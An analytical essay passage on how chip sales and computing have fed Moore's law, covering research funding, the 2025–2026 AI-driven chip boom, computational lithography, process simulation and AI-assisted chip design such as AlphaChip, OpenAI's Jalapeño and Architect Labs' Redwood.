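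This is good evidence for the loop, but also for the importance of outside demand in starting it. Private buyers would not have paid 1962 prices, and without early sales manufacturers would have had much less reason to bring those prices down. The government's orders probably mattered more than its research grants. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which found that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects. Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit at Texas Instruments without government funding, although he knew the military was interested.

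As private sales grew, the share of American semiconductor shipments that went to the government fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977. The government lost its influence as chipmakers designed for their larger customers, and in 1979 the Defense Department began paying for research on the fast, specialised chips it could no longer get. The programme's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988, yet only one aircraft was then receiving its chips. Intel, which had refused to take part, was about to release a processor with more than a million transistors.

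By the 1980s, public research money was small compared with chip sales. If the ten largest chip companies spent even 10% of their 1985 sales on research, that came to $1.3 billion, or 13 times the government's annual contribution to SEMATECH.

### Personal computers and phones

Personal computers are probably the clearest case of better chips creating demand. Intel's first microprocessor put a computer's central processor on one chip, and further price falls made computers affordable for households. Consumer products such as calculators, watches and cars had already grown from 5% of American semiconductor sales in 1960 to 28% in 1979, while the military and aerospace share fell from 50% to 10%.

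American chip shipments rose by about 18% a year between 1971 and 1977, fast enough to pay for the research behind Moore's law. Even if wages rose by 8% a year in that inflationary decade, companies that spent a fixed share of sales on research could have hired about 10% more researchers each year, which is more than the 7% needed to sustain Moore's law.

Phones also depended on cheap, low-power chips, but people bought phones for the radio networks, batteries and screens as well. Rising incomes brought in new customers, and the Semiconductor Industry Association notes that consumer demand increasingly comes from emerging markets. By 2024, computers accounted for 35% of world chip sales, communications for 33% and governments for 1%.

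World chip sales grew by 6.6% a year between 2001 and 2024, too slowly for the loop to have sustained Moore's law alone. If wages rose by 3% a year, spending a fixed share of sales on research would have paid for only 3.6% more researchers each year, about half the 7% average for 1971 to 2014. That is the most the loop could have contributed, assuming cheaper chips caused all the sales growth. If prices fell by 35% a year relative to wages, this sales growth implies an ε of at most about 1.1. If prices fell more slowly, ε could have been higher, but the money available for research would have been the same.

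With r = 5, research effort growing 3.6% a year would increase transistors per chip by about 18% a year. That may help explain why progress slowed in the 2010s, although technical problems also delayed new process nodes. Companies could have made up the difference by spending a larger share of sales on research, but the American companies raised that share by only about three percentage points in 23 years.

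### AI data centres in 2025 and 2026

Demand from AI has broken this pattern. World chip sales rose 26% in 2025, and WSTS reports that sales for computers, including data centres, grew by more than 60%. World sales then more than doubled, reaching $702 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026). Third-quarter sales were $517.7 billion, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data reported in Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026).

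In December 2025, WSTS (2025) forecast chip sales of $975 billion for 2026, but a year later its forecast was $1.8 trillion. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to demand for memory in AI data centres. WSTS expects memory sales to rise 345% in 2026 to $1.02 trillion, an increase that would account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in all chip sales.

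Much of this growth does not fit the economic loop, because prices have risen. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry on track to hit $1 trillion in sales in 2026* describes higher prices on almost all types of microelectronics, and Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) also cites prices as a cause of the rise in forecast sales. If customers buy more at a higher price, something other than a price cut has increased demand, so the boom belongs mostly in d, the outside growth in the equation above.

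Part of the research money comes from chip buyers outside AI. Gartner (2026) expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of a forecast $1.6 trillion in chip revenue in 2026. That leaves about $1 trillion from all other uses, more than the $809 billion that Gartner says the whole industry earned in 2025. Phone and computer makers compete with AI data centres for memory, which is in short supply, so they pay higher prices too.

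Cheaper chips did a great deal to make the demand for AI computing possible, since today's models need far more computation than anyone could have afforded at 1990s prices. But AI also needed better algorithms and large amounts of data, and current spending depends on how much profit companies expect from it. A constant price elasticity ε describes this demand badly, because prices can fall for decades with little effect on a use until it becomes practical, and then demand rises suddenly.

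Rising chip sales could pay for a great deal of research. If the 2026 forecast is right, sales will have risen 2.9-fold in two years. Research effort, growing at 7% a year, takes about 15 years to rise that much. Chipmakers are unlikely to expand research as quickly as sales, because they cannot train engineers that fast and competing for existing ones would push up pay. The share of sales spent on research fell in earlier booms and will probably fall in this one. Companies are also spending heavily on factories. Sales of chipmaking equipment were 45% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' association.

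The industry now depends heavily on one kind of customer. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that AI chips bring in roughly half of the industry's revenue but make up less than 0.2% of the chips sold, and it advises companies to plan for a fall in AI demand. Gartner expects AI data centres to account for 53% of chip revenue by 2030. A study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which I-Connect007 summarises, projects that these data centres could buy $1.2 trillion of chips a year by 2028. Chipmakers that hire researchers based on those forecasts will need AI companies to keep buying chips long enough to pay for the researchers.

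## Computing used to manufacture chips

Chip sales paid for more engineers, while the technological loop works through the computers those engineers use. Apart from circuit design, which has its own software, chipmakers use computing mainly for computational lithography and process simulation. Computational lithography calculates how to distort each mask, and process simulation predicts what a manufacturing step will do to the silicon before anyone tries it on a wafer.

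### Why printing needs computation

A short formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k<sub>1</sub> × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row, which is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. k<sub>1</sub> accounts for everything else, including the design of the mask, the angles at which light reaches it and the chemistry of the coating. For dense lines in a single exposure, k<sub>1</sub> cannot go below 0.25, because below that the optics collect too little of the diffracted light to form separate lines.

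The best machines before EUV use 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The table gives the half-pitch for these immersion machines and both kinds of EUV machine.

| Machine | k<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 | k<sub>1</sub> = 0.3 | k<sub>1</sub> = 0.25 (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion (193 nm, aperture 1.35) | 71 nm | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV (13.5 nm, aperture 0.33) | 20 nm | 12 nm | 10 nm |
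| High-NA EUV (13.5 nm, aperture 0.55) | 12 nm | 7 nm | 6 nm |

Lowering k<sub>1</sub> from 0.5 to 0.3 shrinks the pattern by a factor of 1.67, or about one and a half process nodes. Moving from an ordinary EUV machine to a much more expensive High-NA one shrinks it by the same factor. Engineers also lower k<sub>1</sub> by shaping the light and improving the coating, so computing accounts for only part of the reduction.

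Buehler-Garcia (2026) argues in *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI* that each advance in mask correction has made another node possible at much lower cost than printing in several passes or buying new machines. Buehler-Garcia works for Synopsys, which sells correction software, but the formula supports the argument until k<sub>1</sub> reaches 0.25. At that limit, further correction doesn't help, and a chipmaker has to print the layer in several passes or buy a better machine. Moving from immersion to EUV shrinks the pattern by a factor of 3.5, while lowering k<sub>1</sub> from 0.5 to 0.25 shrinks it by only a factor of 2.

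### Correcting the mask edge by edge

At a low k<sub>1</sub>, corners print round, lines come out too short, and a line's width depends on what is next to it. Engineers first corrected for this with fixed rules, such as widening the end of every line into a hammerhead. As features shrank, each shape's image came to depend on too many neighbours for simple rules to work, so engineers turned to simulation to decide how to move each edge of the mask, a method known as optical proximity correction.

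Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, describe a current version from Nvidia and IMEC, a Belgian research centre. The software cuts the outline of every shape into short segments and then repeats five steps:

1. Simulate the image that the mask would form and the outline it would leave in the coating.
2. Measure how far that outline lies from the target at each segment.
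3. Propose a move for each segment, based on the error and on how strongly the print responds to changes in the mask.
4. Check that a mask maker could produce the new shapes, which must not be too narrow or too close together.
5. Keep the moves that pass and simulate again.

Suppose a printed edge falls 4 nm short, and moving the mask edge by 1 nm shifts the print by 2 nm. The software then moves the mask edge by 2 nm. This also disturbs the neighbouring shapes, so the software has to repeat the correction. The conventional method that the team used as its reference takes 16 rounds.

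Simulating the image often takes about half of the computing time. Light reaches the mask from many directions, and each direction produces a slightly different image. Adding up all these images separately would take too long, so the software uses a shorter sum:

image = Σ w<sub>k</sub> |M ⊗ Φ<sub>k</sub>|<sup>2</sup>

M is the light leaving the mask. Each Φ<sub>k</sub> is a fixed pattern describing part of the optics' effect, w<sub>k</sub> is its weight, and ⊗ is convolution, a kind of blurring that computers can do quickly. Because the optics are the same across the chip, the software can reuse the patterns everywhere. It then blurs the image a little more to imitate the coating's chemistry, and draws the printed outline wherever the brightness crosses a threshold.

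Optical proximity correction is the strongest candidate for a use of computing in manufacturing that made new nodes possible. While chipmakers waited for EUV, they had to keep shrinking their patterns with 193 nm light, and nobody could have adjusted billions of shapes by hand. For some layers, though, they could have used looser patterns and more passes, so in those cases computing reduced the node's cost rather than making it possible.

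### Solving for the whole mask

Optical proximity correction starts from the target pattern and nudges its edges. Inverse lithography treats the whole mask as unknown and searches for the one that prints best. If T is the target and F(M) is the pattern that a mask M would print, the software looks for the M that minimises

Σ |F(M) − T|

added up over every point of the layer. It usually adds penalties for shapes that are hard to make and for patterns that fail when the machine is slightly out of focus.

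No formula gives the answer directly, because many different masks print the same pattern and none prints a perfectly sharp corner. The software therefore starts with a guess, calculates how a small change at each point of the mask would affect the total error, and adjusts all the points together. *Advances in Inverse Lithography* (2022) notes that the same mathematics is used to train neural networks, where it is called back-propagation. As early as 1981, Saleh and Sayegh at the University of Wisconsin-Madison flipped random pixels of a simulated mask and kept the changes that improved the result, until it stopped improving.

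The best masks have curved edges, often with small extra shapes nearby that help the main ones to print but do not print themselves. Curves require more computing because the software has to describe and check far more than a set of straight segments that move in or out. According to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, inverse lithography typically takes ten times as much computing as ordinary correction. Users report that a single mask can occupy more than 10,000 processor cores for several days, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Up Computational Lithography With The Power And Parallelism Of GPUs*. For years chipmakers used inverse lithography mostly on small trouble spots on a chip.

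Nvidia blames slow computation for keeping accurate inverse lithography from being used on whole chips, but mask-writing machines were also an obstacle. Older machines built every pattern out of rectangles, and a smooth curve takes a great many small ones. Nvidia points out that newer multi-beam writers draw a mask in a fixed time, regardless of its complexity. Mask makers still needed new ways to check that they could produce the curved shapes. Yang and Ren (2024), in *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Lithography Towards High Quality Curvy Mask Generation*, called this a major challenge for large-scale production, and SemiWiki reports that the checks can take a large part of the total correction time.

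In 2025, TSMC worked on multi-beam mask writers and the accuracy of curved patterns for A14, its 2028 node. A14 is due more than four decades after the Wisconsin experiments. This progress required both faster chips and the multi-beam writers. So far, inverse lithography has mainly let patterns print more reliably, which raises yields and lowers costs. It is hard to judge from outside TSMC whether A14 could be made without it.

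### How the load grew with the chips

Each new node puts about twice as many shapes on the same area, and a computer has to correct all of them. The calculation for each shape has also become harder. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues explain that mask features are now so small that the mask's thickness scatters the light, an effect older models ignored. EUV adds shadows, because its light strikes the mask at an angle, and random variation, because so few photons reach each spot. Printing a layer in several passes multiplies the number of masks. The team calls computational lithography by far the largest computing workload in chip manufacturing.

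Buehler-Garcia's chart of run time per square millimetre, from the 28 nm node to 2 nm and beyond, uses a logarithmic scale up to 100,000. According to eeNews Europe's *TSMC, Synopsys using Nvidia's AI-capable cuLitho for production*, a typical set of masks could take 30 million hours or more of processor time, or about 3,400 years on a single processor. Nvidia's H100 chip requires 89 masks, each of which took up to half a month on conventional processors, according to Electronic Design. If 30 million hours covered 89 masks, each would take about 340,000 hours, or a day and a half on 10,000 processors.

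Better methods have limited the amount of computing needed. Word and Zhang, engineers at the software company Mentor Graphics, describe a change of method around the 45 nm node. The older method calculated the light at chosen points. Smaller nodes required more points and more computation per point, so simulation time grew exponentially. The newer method divides the layout into frames and simulates each frame as a whole. The time per frame stays the same and each node adds only slightly more frames, so the total time grows linearly. Other demands, such as more masks and more accurate physics, still add to the computing required.

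This growth matters for the technological loop because better computers can keep correction affordable without freeing any money or engineers for other research. Suppose a new node doubles the number of shapes on a chip and each shape takes 50% more computing to correct. The total computing load triples, so even if the same money buys twice as much computing, correcting a chip costs 50% more.

Faster computers still made a large difference. A mask that takes two weeks would take 38 years on computers 1,000 times slower. Better chips therefore did help produce the next generation of chips, but much of the gain went to offsetting difficulties that smaller transistors had created, so the effect is hardly visible in the time per mask alone.

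The computing is still a small expense for a chipmaker. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that correcting 30 full-size layers a day would take 40,690 conventional servers. If each server costs $15,000 and lasts three years, they would cost about $200 million a year, or 0.5% of what TSMC expected to spend on buildings and equipment in 2025. A chipmaker could easily afford to double the computing if that saved even a few weeks in developing a node.

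### What graphics processors added

By 2015 to 2017, the speed of a conventional processor on a single task was growing by less than 4% a year, according to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. Faster correction therefore had to come from running many calculations at the same time, which graphics processors do well.

Moving only the image simulation to graphics processors brings limited gains. If simulation takes half the time, speeding it up can at most double the speed of the whole job, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The remaining work is mostly geometry, such as combining shapes and searching for neighbours that are too close. Graphics processors handle this work poorly because it uses data scattered across memory and requires different steps for different shapes.

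In 2023 Nvidia introduced cuLitho, a library that runs all the main steps on graphics processors. For example, it sorts the shapes into a tree of nested boxes so that a search for neighbours can skip most of the chip. TechPowerUp reported Nvidia's forecast that fabs could soon produce three to five times as many masks a day, and a statement by TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that the library could let TSMC use inverse lithography more broadly. Design & Reuse's *TSMC and Synopsys Bring Breakthrough NVIDIA Computational Lithography Platform to Production* gives results from the two companies' joint tests.

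Mukhopadhyay and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They corrected 25 layouts for IMEC's 3 nm node, containing 1.6 billion shapes, on both kinds of processor. They also trained a neural network to predict the finished mask. Starting ordinary correction from this prediction halves the number of rounds needed. The times exclude training, which engineers have to do only once for a given optical model and type of layout.

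| Case | Gain over conventional processors |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and TSMC's tests, curved masks | 45 times faster |
| Nvidia and TSMC's tests, straight-edged masks | Nearly 60 times faster |
| IMEC layouts, graphics processors alone | 34 times faster |
| IMEC layouts, with the neural network | 57 times faster |
| IMEC layouts, with the neural network and correction at three focus settings | 24 times faster |
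| Estimated computing cost per layer, at the 57-fold speed-up | 5.7 times lower |
| TSMC's own use, June 2026 | 20–50% better cost-effectiveness or cycle time |

The last row comes from an announcement by Nvidia (2026), which also reported that TSMC's cost of ownership stayed the same. Nvidia has an incentive to quote the largest gain it can, so this modest figure, far below the 2023 forecast, is probably the best guide to what cuLitho has done in a working fab.

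Several things could explain the gap. A graphics system costs much more than an ordinary server, so a 57-fold gain in speed cuts costs only 5.7-fold. TSMC had also spent years tuning its existing software, and some of its work may still run on conventional processors. It may also have used part of the speed gain to make corrections more accurate. In the IMEC tests, the added accuracy of correcting for three focus settings instead of one reduced the speed gain from 57-fold to 24-fold.

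The team printed wafers with both sets of masks and took about 1.5 million measurements from electron microscope images. The masks corrected at three focus settings printed properly over a focus range of 80 nm, compared with 59 nm for the other set, and reduced the average error in line width from 3.7 to 3.0 nm. With a wider focus range, fewer chips fail when the wafer is slightly out of focus.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that this kind of correction is prohibitively expensive on conventional processors. On graphics processors, it took only about 2.4 times as long as correction at one focus setting. If the ratio is the same on conventional processors, a chipmaker could have paid for it on the most important layers. Graphics processors made better masks cheaper and faster to produce, but there is no sign yet that any node depended on them.

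### Simulating the process itself

Process simulation follows the manufacturing steps in order and produces a three-dimensional model of the transistor. For doping, in which a machine fires impurity atoms into the silicon, it calculates how deep the atoms go and how far they spread when the fab heats the wafer. The spread grows roughly with the square root of the heating time. For etching, it tracks the shape of the surface as gases remove material at different speeds in different directions.

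A second program divides this model into small cells. It calculates the voltage in each cell, the electron flow that voltage would cause, and how those electrons would change the voltage, then repeats the cycle until the voltage and electron flow are consistent. Engineers use the results to predict how much current the transistor carries and how much it leaks. Simulations of the smallest transistors also need corrections from quantum mechanics, because electrons can pass through very thin barriers.

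These models replace some trial and error. Without them, engineers divide a batch of wafers into groups, process each group with different settings and measure the transistors at the end. Five settings with three possible values each give 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, combinations. A good model can rule out most of them, so the fab has to try only a few.

Simulation can also reveal side effects before engineers make a wafer. In an example from Buehler-Garcia, mechanical stress distorts a trench that cuts through a row of transistor gates. Once a model predicts how far the trench will shift, the correction software can draw it slightly out of place on the mask so that the stress moves it into the correct position.

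TSMC also simulates the chemistry of new materials. Nvidia said in 2026 that its software made these simulations 50 times faster on average. With that speed-up, TSMC could screen 50 times as many candidates in the same time. It would gain much less from simulating larger samples of a material. The computing time of common methods grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a 50-fold speed-up allows a sample less than four times as large.

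All this probably brings new process nodes sooner and saves money on test wafers, but how much is uncertain. Nvidia gives no figure for the wafers or months that TSMC saved, and chipmakers have little reason to reveal such figures to competitors. A simulation that runs 50 times faster speeds up development by less than that, because the candidates that pass it still have to be made and tested in the fab.

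### Where test wafers remain necessary

The models depend on measurements from wafers. Buehler-Garcia's procedure for building a lithography model starts by measuring printed patterns, then repeats a cycle of fitting and checking 12 to 48 times. A new coating or type of transistor needs new measurements, so models are least reliable when engineers are trying something unfamiliar, which is also when the models would save the most.

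Rare defects are harder still. If a chip has 10 billion connections and each has a one in 10 billion chance of failing, the average chip has one failure and only 37% of chips have none. Halving the failure rate would raise the yield to 61%. Engineers cannot use a model to find the cause of such failures unless the model already includes it. They have to make large numbers of chips, find the bad connections and trace them back to a machine or a material.

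TSMC reports that its development of the 2 nm node moved in 2025 from settling the basic process to raising yields. Its work on A14 already included learning from yields, about three years before planned production. Computing also helps raise yields. TSMC uses machine learning to analyze hundreds of thousands of process measurements from thousands of steps, and Nvidia reports that this significantly reduced variation in the process.

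Faster computing can speed up development only so much, because wafers still take time to go through the fab. Suppose a chip has 89 layers and each takes a day, so a test wafer takes about 13 weeks. If engineers wait two weeks for new masks before each test, one round takes 15 weeks and five rounds take 75. Getting the masks instantly would save 10 of those weeks, or 13%. The true saving would be smaller, because the fab can start on the lower layers while computers are still working on the masks for the upper ones.

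A model that made one of those five rounds unnecessary would save 15 weeks, even if it ran no faster than before. Computing therefore speeds up the development of a new node mainly by giving engineers answers they would otherwise have needed a wafer to find. Calculating the same answers faster has a limited effect, because each wafer still spends 13 weeks in the fab.

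## Computing and AI used to design chips

Every mask calculation starts from a finished layout. In the early 1970s people drew the layout by hand, and now design automation software produces nearly all of it from code. Since about 2020, AI systems have taken over parts of the work that the older software left to engineers.

### From drafting tables to software

Federico Faggin joined Intel in April 1970 to design the 4004. He worked out the circuits with Masatoshi Shima, an engineer from the Japanese calculator company that had ordered the chip. Drafters then drew its 2,300 transistors in pencil at hundreds of times their actual size. Technicians cut the drawings into sheets of red film, and cameras shrank the result onto the masks. The first wafers came back at the end of the year.

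Nobody could draw a modern chip this way. At 100 transistors a day, one person would need about 320,000 years for a chip with 8 billion. Copying repeated parts would save a lot of that time, but not nearly enough. Engineers now rely on software for most of the following steps:

1. Engineers write code that specifies which data moves where on each tick of the chip's clock. They call this description the register-transfer level, or RTL.
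2. In synthesis, software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates. It picks each gate from a library of small ready-made circuits, the standard cells.
3. In placement, software gives every cell and every larger block a position on the chip.
4. In routing, software draws the wires between them, in a dozen or more layers of metal.
5. In verification, engineers and software check that the design does what it should, that signals arrive on time and that the fab can print the layout.

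The finished layout then goes to the manufacturer, a handoff known as tape-out.

Each step trades off speed, power and area. The simplest circuit for adding two 32-digit binary numbers passes the carry along one digit at a time, through 32 stages. A tree-shaped circuit needs about five levels, since 2<sup>5</sup> is 32, but it uses more gates. Synthesis software chooses between such versions based on how fast the designer needs the circuit to be.

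Verification often takes as much work as design, because mistakes are expensive. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers wrongly, and the recall cost the company $475 million.

Skilled designers could pack transistors more tightly than software could with standard cells, so for decades chipmakers kept drawing their most important circuits by hand. They automated the rest, despite the looser layouts, because they had no other way to use all the transistors available at each new node.

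### The design productivity gap

The industry's roadmaps tracked designers' output in transistors per engineer per month. In the 1999 edition of the international roadmap, the number of logic transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year and output per engineer by only 21%. The industry called the difference the design productivity gap.

At these rates, a company that filled each new chip with newly designed logic would have had to enlarge its design team by 31% a year, or 14-fold in ten years. Even at the slower pace of Moore's law, the team would have had to grow almost fivefold. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort in the whole industry only doubled in ten years, so companies must have closed most of the gap in some other way.

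Design teams handled more transistors per engineer largely by designing less of each chip from scratch. A memory array repeats one small cell millions of times, an eight-core processor repeats one core eight times, and companies license blocks from each other. This reuse also makes transistors per engineer a poor measure of design work, because an engineer can add many transistors with little effort by doubling the size of a memory array.

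Growth of 21% a year multiplies each engineer's output 45-fold in 20 years, far more than in most professions, so the gap is not a sign that the software was bad. The roadmap's 2001 edition estimated that a chip for a handheld device cost about $15 million to design and would have cost about $342 million with 1993 methods. That 23-fold saving looks too large, because if output per engineer rose by 21% a year, the cost would have fallen less than fivefold in those eight years.

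Design teams still grew. Sunil Shenoy, a former senior vice president of engineering at Intel, recalls that one or two engineers designed a chip when he started four decades ago, and that a single project later took years and "enormous engineering teams". He was speaking in support of Architect Labs, a start-up that automates chip design, and leading processors of the mid-1980s already took more than one or two engineers. But design costs also rose, roughly tripling between the 10 nm and 5 nm nodes in the McKinsey estimates. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled at each of the two steps, from 10 nm to 7 nm and from 7 nm to 5 nm, the design cost per transistor still fell by about a quarter.

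### AlphaChip and its critics

Placement was the first step where machine learning attracted wide attention. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, described a system, later named AlphaChip, that positions macros, which are large ready-made blocks, mostly memory. One section of a chip can have hundreds of macros among millions of standard cells, and engineers typically spent weeks arranging the macros.

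AlphaChip treats the task like a board game. A neural network takes the circuit as a graph, with a point for each component and a line for each connection, and places one macro at a time on a grid. A conventional method then fits the standard cells around the macros by treating the wires as springs. The arrangement gets a score, which is worse if the estimated wires are long or if the wires or cells are too crowded. Training makes the moves that led to good scores more likely. Google first trained the network on blocks from earlier chips, and the network could then place the macros of a new block in under six hours.

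Google uses AlphaChip for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips in its data centres. In 2024 the company reported that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with wires 3.2% shorter on average than in its engineers' placements, and 25 blocks of a later generation, Trillium, with wires 6.2% shorter. If the engineers used AlphaChip's placement only where it beat theirs, these averages overstate how much it would shorten the wires in a typical block.

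Other researchers doubted that the method was better than older ones. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google had released only part of the code, so they reconstructed the rest. They tested it against simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. Simulated annealing usually got better scores than Google's method, and a commercial tool from Cadence usually produced shorter wires. The team also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial tool, which Google had not mentioned in its 2021 paper. Igor Markov, another chip design researcher, argued that Google had compared its method with weak baselines.

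Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing, stopped the training too soon, and tested on nodes as old as 45 nm. They wrote that the starting positions served only to group the standard cells, and that the results were just as good without them. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, looked into the complaints and let the paper stand with an addendum.

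The objection about earlier blocks is strong, because learning from past chips is AlphaChip's main addition to older methods. But nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison on its TPU blocks, because they are trade secrets. Google evidently finds AlphaChip useful, but it is still unclear whether it beats the best conventional tools given the same amount of computing. Either way, the gain is modest compared with that from a traditional new node, which shortened every wire by about 30%.

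### Jalapeño

By 2025 general-purpose AI models could write and rewrite RTL, so they could help with far more of the design than placement. OpenAI used its models to help design Jalapeño, its first chip, which is meant for running trained AI models rather than training them. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that the company's models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI's engineers planned the architecture around how language models use memory and networks. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied networking technology, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

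The nine months cover only part of the project. They began with the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and the concept for the architecture dates from late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. They still call that extremely fast, and Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, says OpenAI halved the usual development time. It is hard to say how much of this came from AI, because OpenAI also had a strong team, a lot of money and an experienced partner in Broadcom, and nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

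The arithmetic circuits provide better evidence, because engineers could compare the AI's versions with their own. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026) describes how OpenAI started using GPT-4o, by then an old model, on these circuits in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector units, which process lists of numbers, and by about 10% in the matrix units. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. In August OpenAI had put the saving in the vector units at 8%, so the figure may depend on what OpenAI counts.

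These percentages apply to parts of the chip. If the matrix units filled 30% of the chip, making them 10% smaller would save 3% of its total area. The team could use that space for more arithmetic, but it would not change the chip much.

Jalapeño's overall performance is weaker evidence of AI's contribution. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, on three publicly available models. But those Nvidia chips use an older TSMC node and an older type of memory. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is the fairer comparison, since it uses the same 3 nm node and type of memory as Jalapeño. In theory, Jalapeño can do about 19 trillion low-precision operations per second per watt, and Rubin between 15 and 19 trillion,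 depending on its power setting.

In practice, Jalapeño did better than that suggests. It produced more output per watt than Nvidia's latest published results for Rubin and about the same output per dollar. OpenAI supplied all the figures for its own chip, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests. The tests used single short exchanges, which are easier to tune for than the long sessions of an AI agent.

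AI continued to improve the Jalapeño chip's performance after it was built, through software alone. Each model needs its own low-level programs to run well on a given chip. For selected parts of one model, AI wrote programs that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those by OpenAI's human experts.

### Rewriting AMD's circuits

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which extends the method to another company's chips. AMD had already heavily optimised the circuits of its flagship graphics processor. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL for important blocks, and 凤凰网 reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area, the three quantities that designers trade off against each other. AMD included some of the changes in chips it recently sent to be manufactured and saved others for later versions. It also checked similar work on its next flagship processor,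 where the gains were below 10%.

OpenAI estimates that the graphics work achieved about a year's normal progress in less than five months, which would be at least 2.4 times the usual rate. This is the company's own estimate, and the 14% is the best result for any block, so the average must be lower. Still, this is stronger evidence than Jalapeño's nine months, because the models started from a design that experienced engineers had already refined, and AMD was willing to pay to manufacture the result. A mistake in those blocks would be very expensive for AMD, so its engineers had a strong reason to check them carefully.

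### Redwood

Architect Labs went further in replacing engineers. Two people wrote a specification for Redwood, an AI chip for robots, drones and similar devices. The company's AI system then produced all the RTL, plus the tests, drivers and low-level programs, in under two weeks. When the architects change the specification, the system can usually rebuild and recheck everything within 48 hours.

Redwood has run real AI models, including Qwen, but only on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits can be rewired after manufacture. Engineers use FPGAs to try out a design without a fab. The company found no bugs when it moved the first version from simulation to the FPGA. Its tests exercised more than 95% of the code and functions of every block, but this does not prove that those parts are correct in every situation.

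The comparison with existing chips relies on a projection. Architect Labs measured Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano running an AI model, and used its FPGA measurements of Redwood to estimate how the chip would perform if Samsung made it at 8 nm. The estimate is 1.75 times the Orin's throughput at 1.9 times lower power. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Redwood's two weeks are also not comparable with Jalapeño's nine months, because the nine months ended with a design ready for manufacture at 3 nm.

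Redwood is a small example of the technological loop. According to 半导体行业观察's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), an AI model running on Redwood found ways to improve the chip's own timing and programs. Some such improvements are to be expected in a design only weeks old, so the harder test is whether a model can keep finding them after several rounds.

In November the company let its system choose the architecture as well. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) presents a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set, developed as far as a finished layout. People's main contribution was to decide what the processor should be good at, by picking 25 test programs and letting the AI tune its design on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). In simulation, Frostbite averaged 4.59 times the performance per watt of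 an existing processor core across all 25 programs. On the 15 that the AI had not used, the figure was 3.83 (Downing, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, 2026). The other ten must therefore have averaged about 6, so some of the overall gain came from tuning the design to those programs.

The core in that comparison runs instructions strictly in order, while the fastest laptop and server cores rearrange them to avoid waiting. Frostbite has not been shown to beat those faster cores. Design speed is also a poor guide to quality. An AI agent called Design Conductor turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours, but TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* puts the processor's simulated performance at about the level of a cheap Intel chip from 2011.

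### Better designs and denser chips

None of these projects made transistors smaller. When OpenAI's models shrank a multiplier by 15%, the new version did the same job with fewer or simpler gates. That left room for other circuits, so the same area of silicon could do more computation. But the transistor density that Moore's law describes depends mainly on how finely the fab can print.

| Change | Transistors per square millimetre | Computation per dollar |
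|---|---|---|
| A traditional new node | Doubles | Up to twice as much, before the higher cost of processing each wafer |
| A circuit that needs 10% less area | About the same | Up to 11% more from that circuit's share of the chip |
| A program that runs 1.5 times faster | The same | 1.5 times as much for that program |
| A design that takes nine months less | The same | The same gain, nine months sooner |

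A traditional node halved a circuit's area, which would take almost seven successive 10% reductions. Recent nodes have brought smaller gains. TSMC says its 2 nm node increases chip density by a little over 15% compared with its 3 nm node, which is about the size of OpenAI's best result on an AMD block. But the node's gain applies to the whole chip, and AMD can still use the new node after improving the block.

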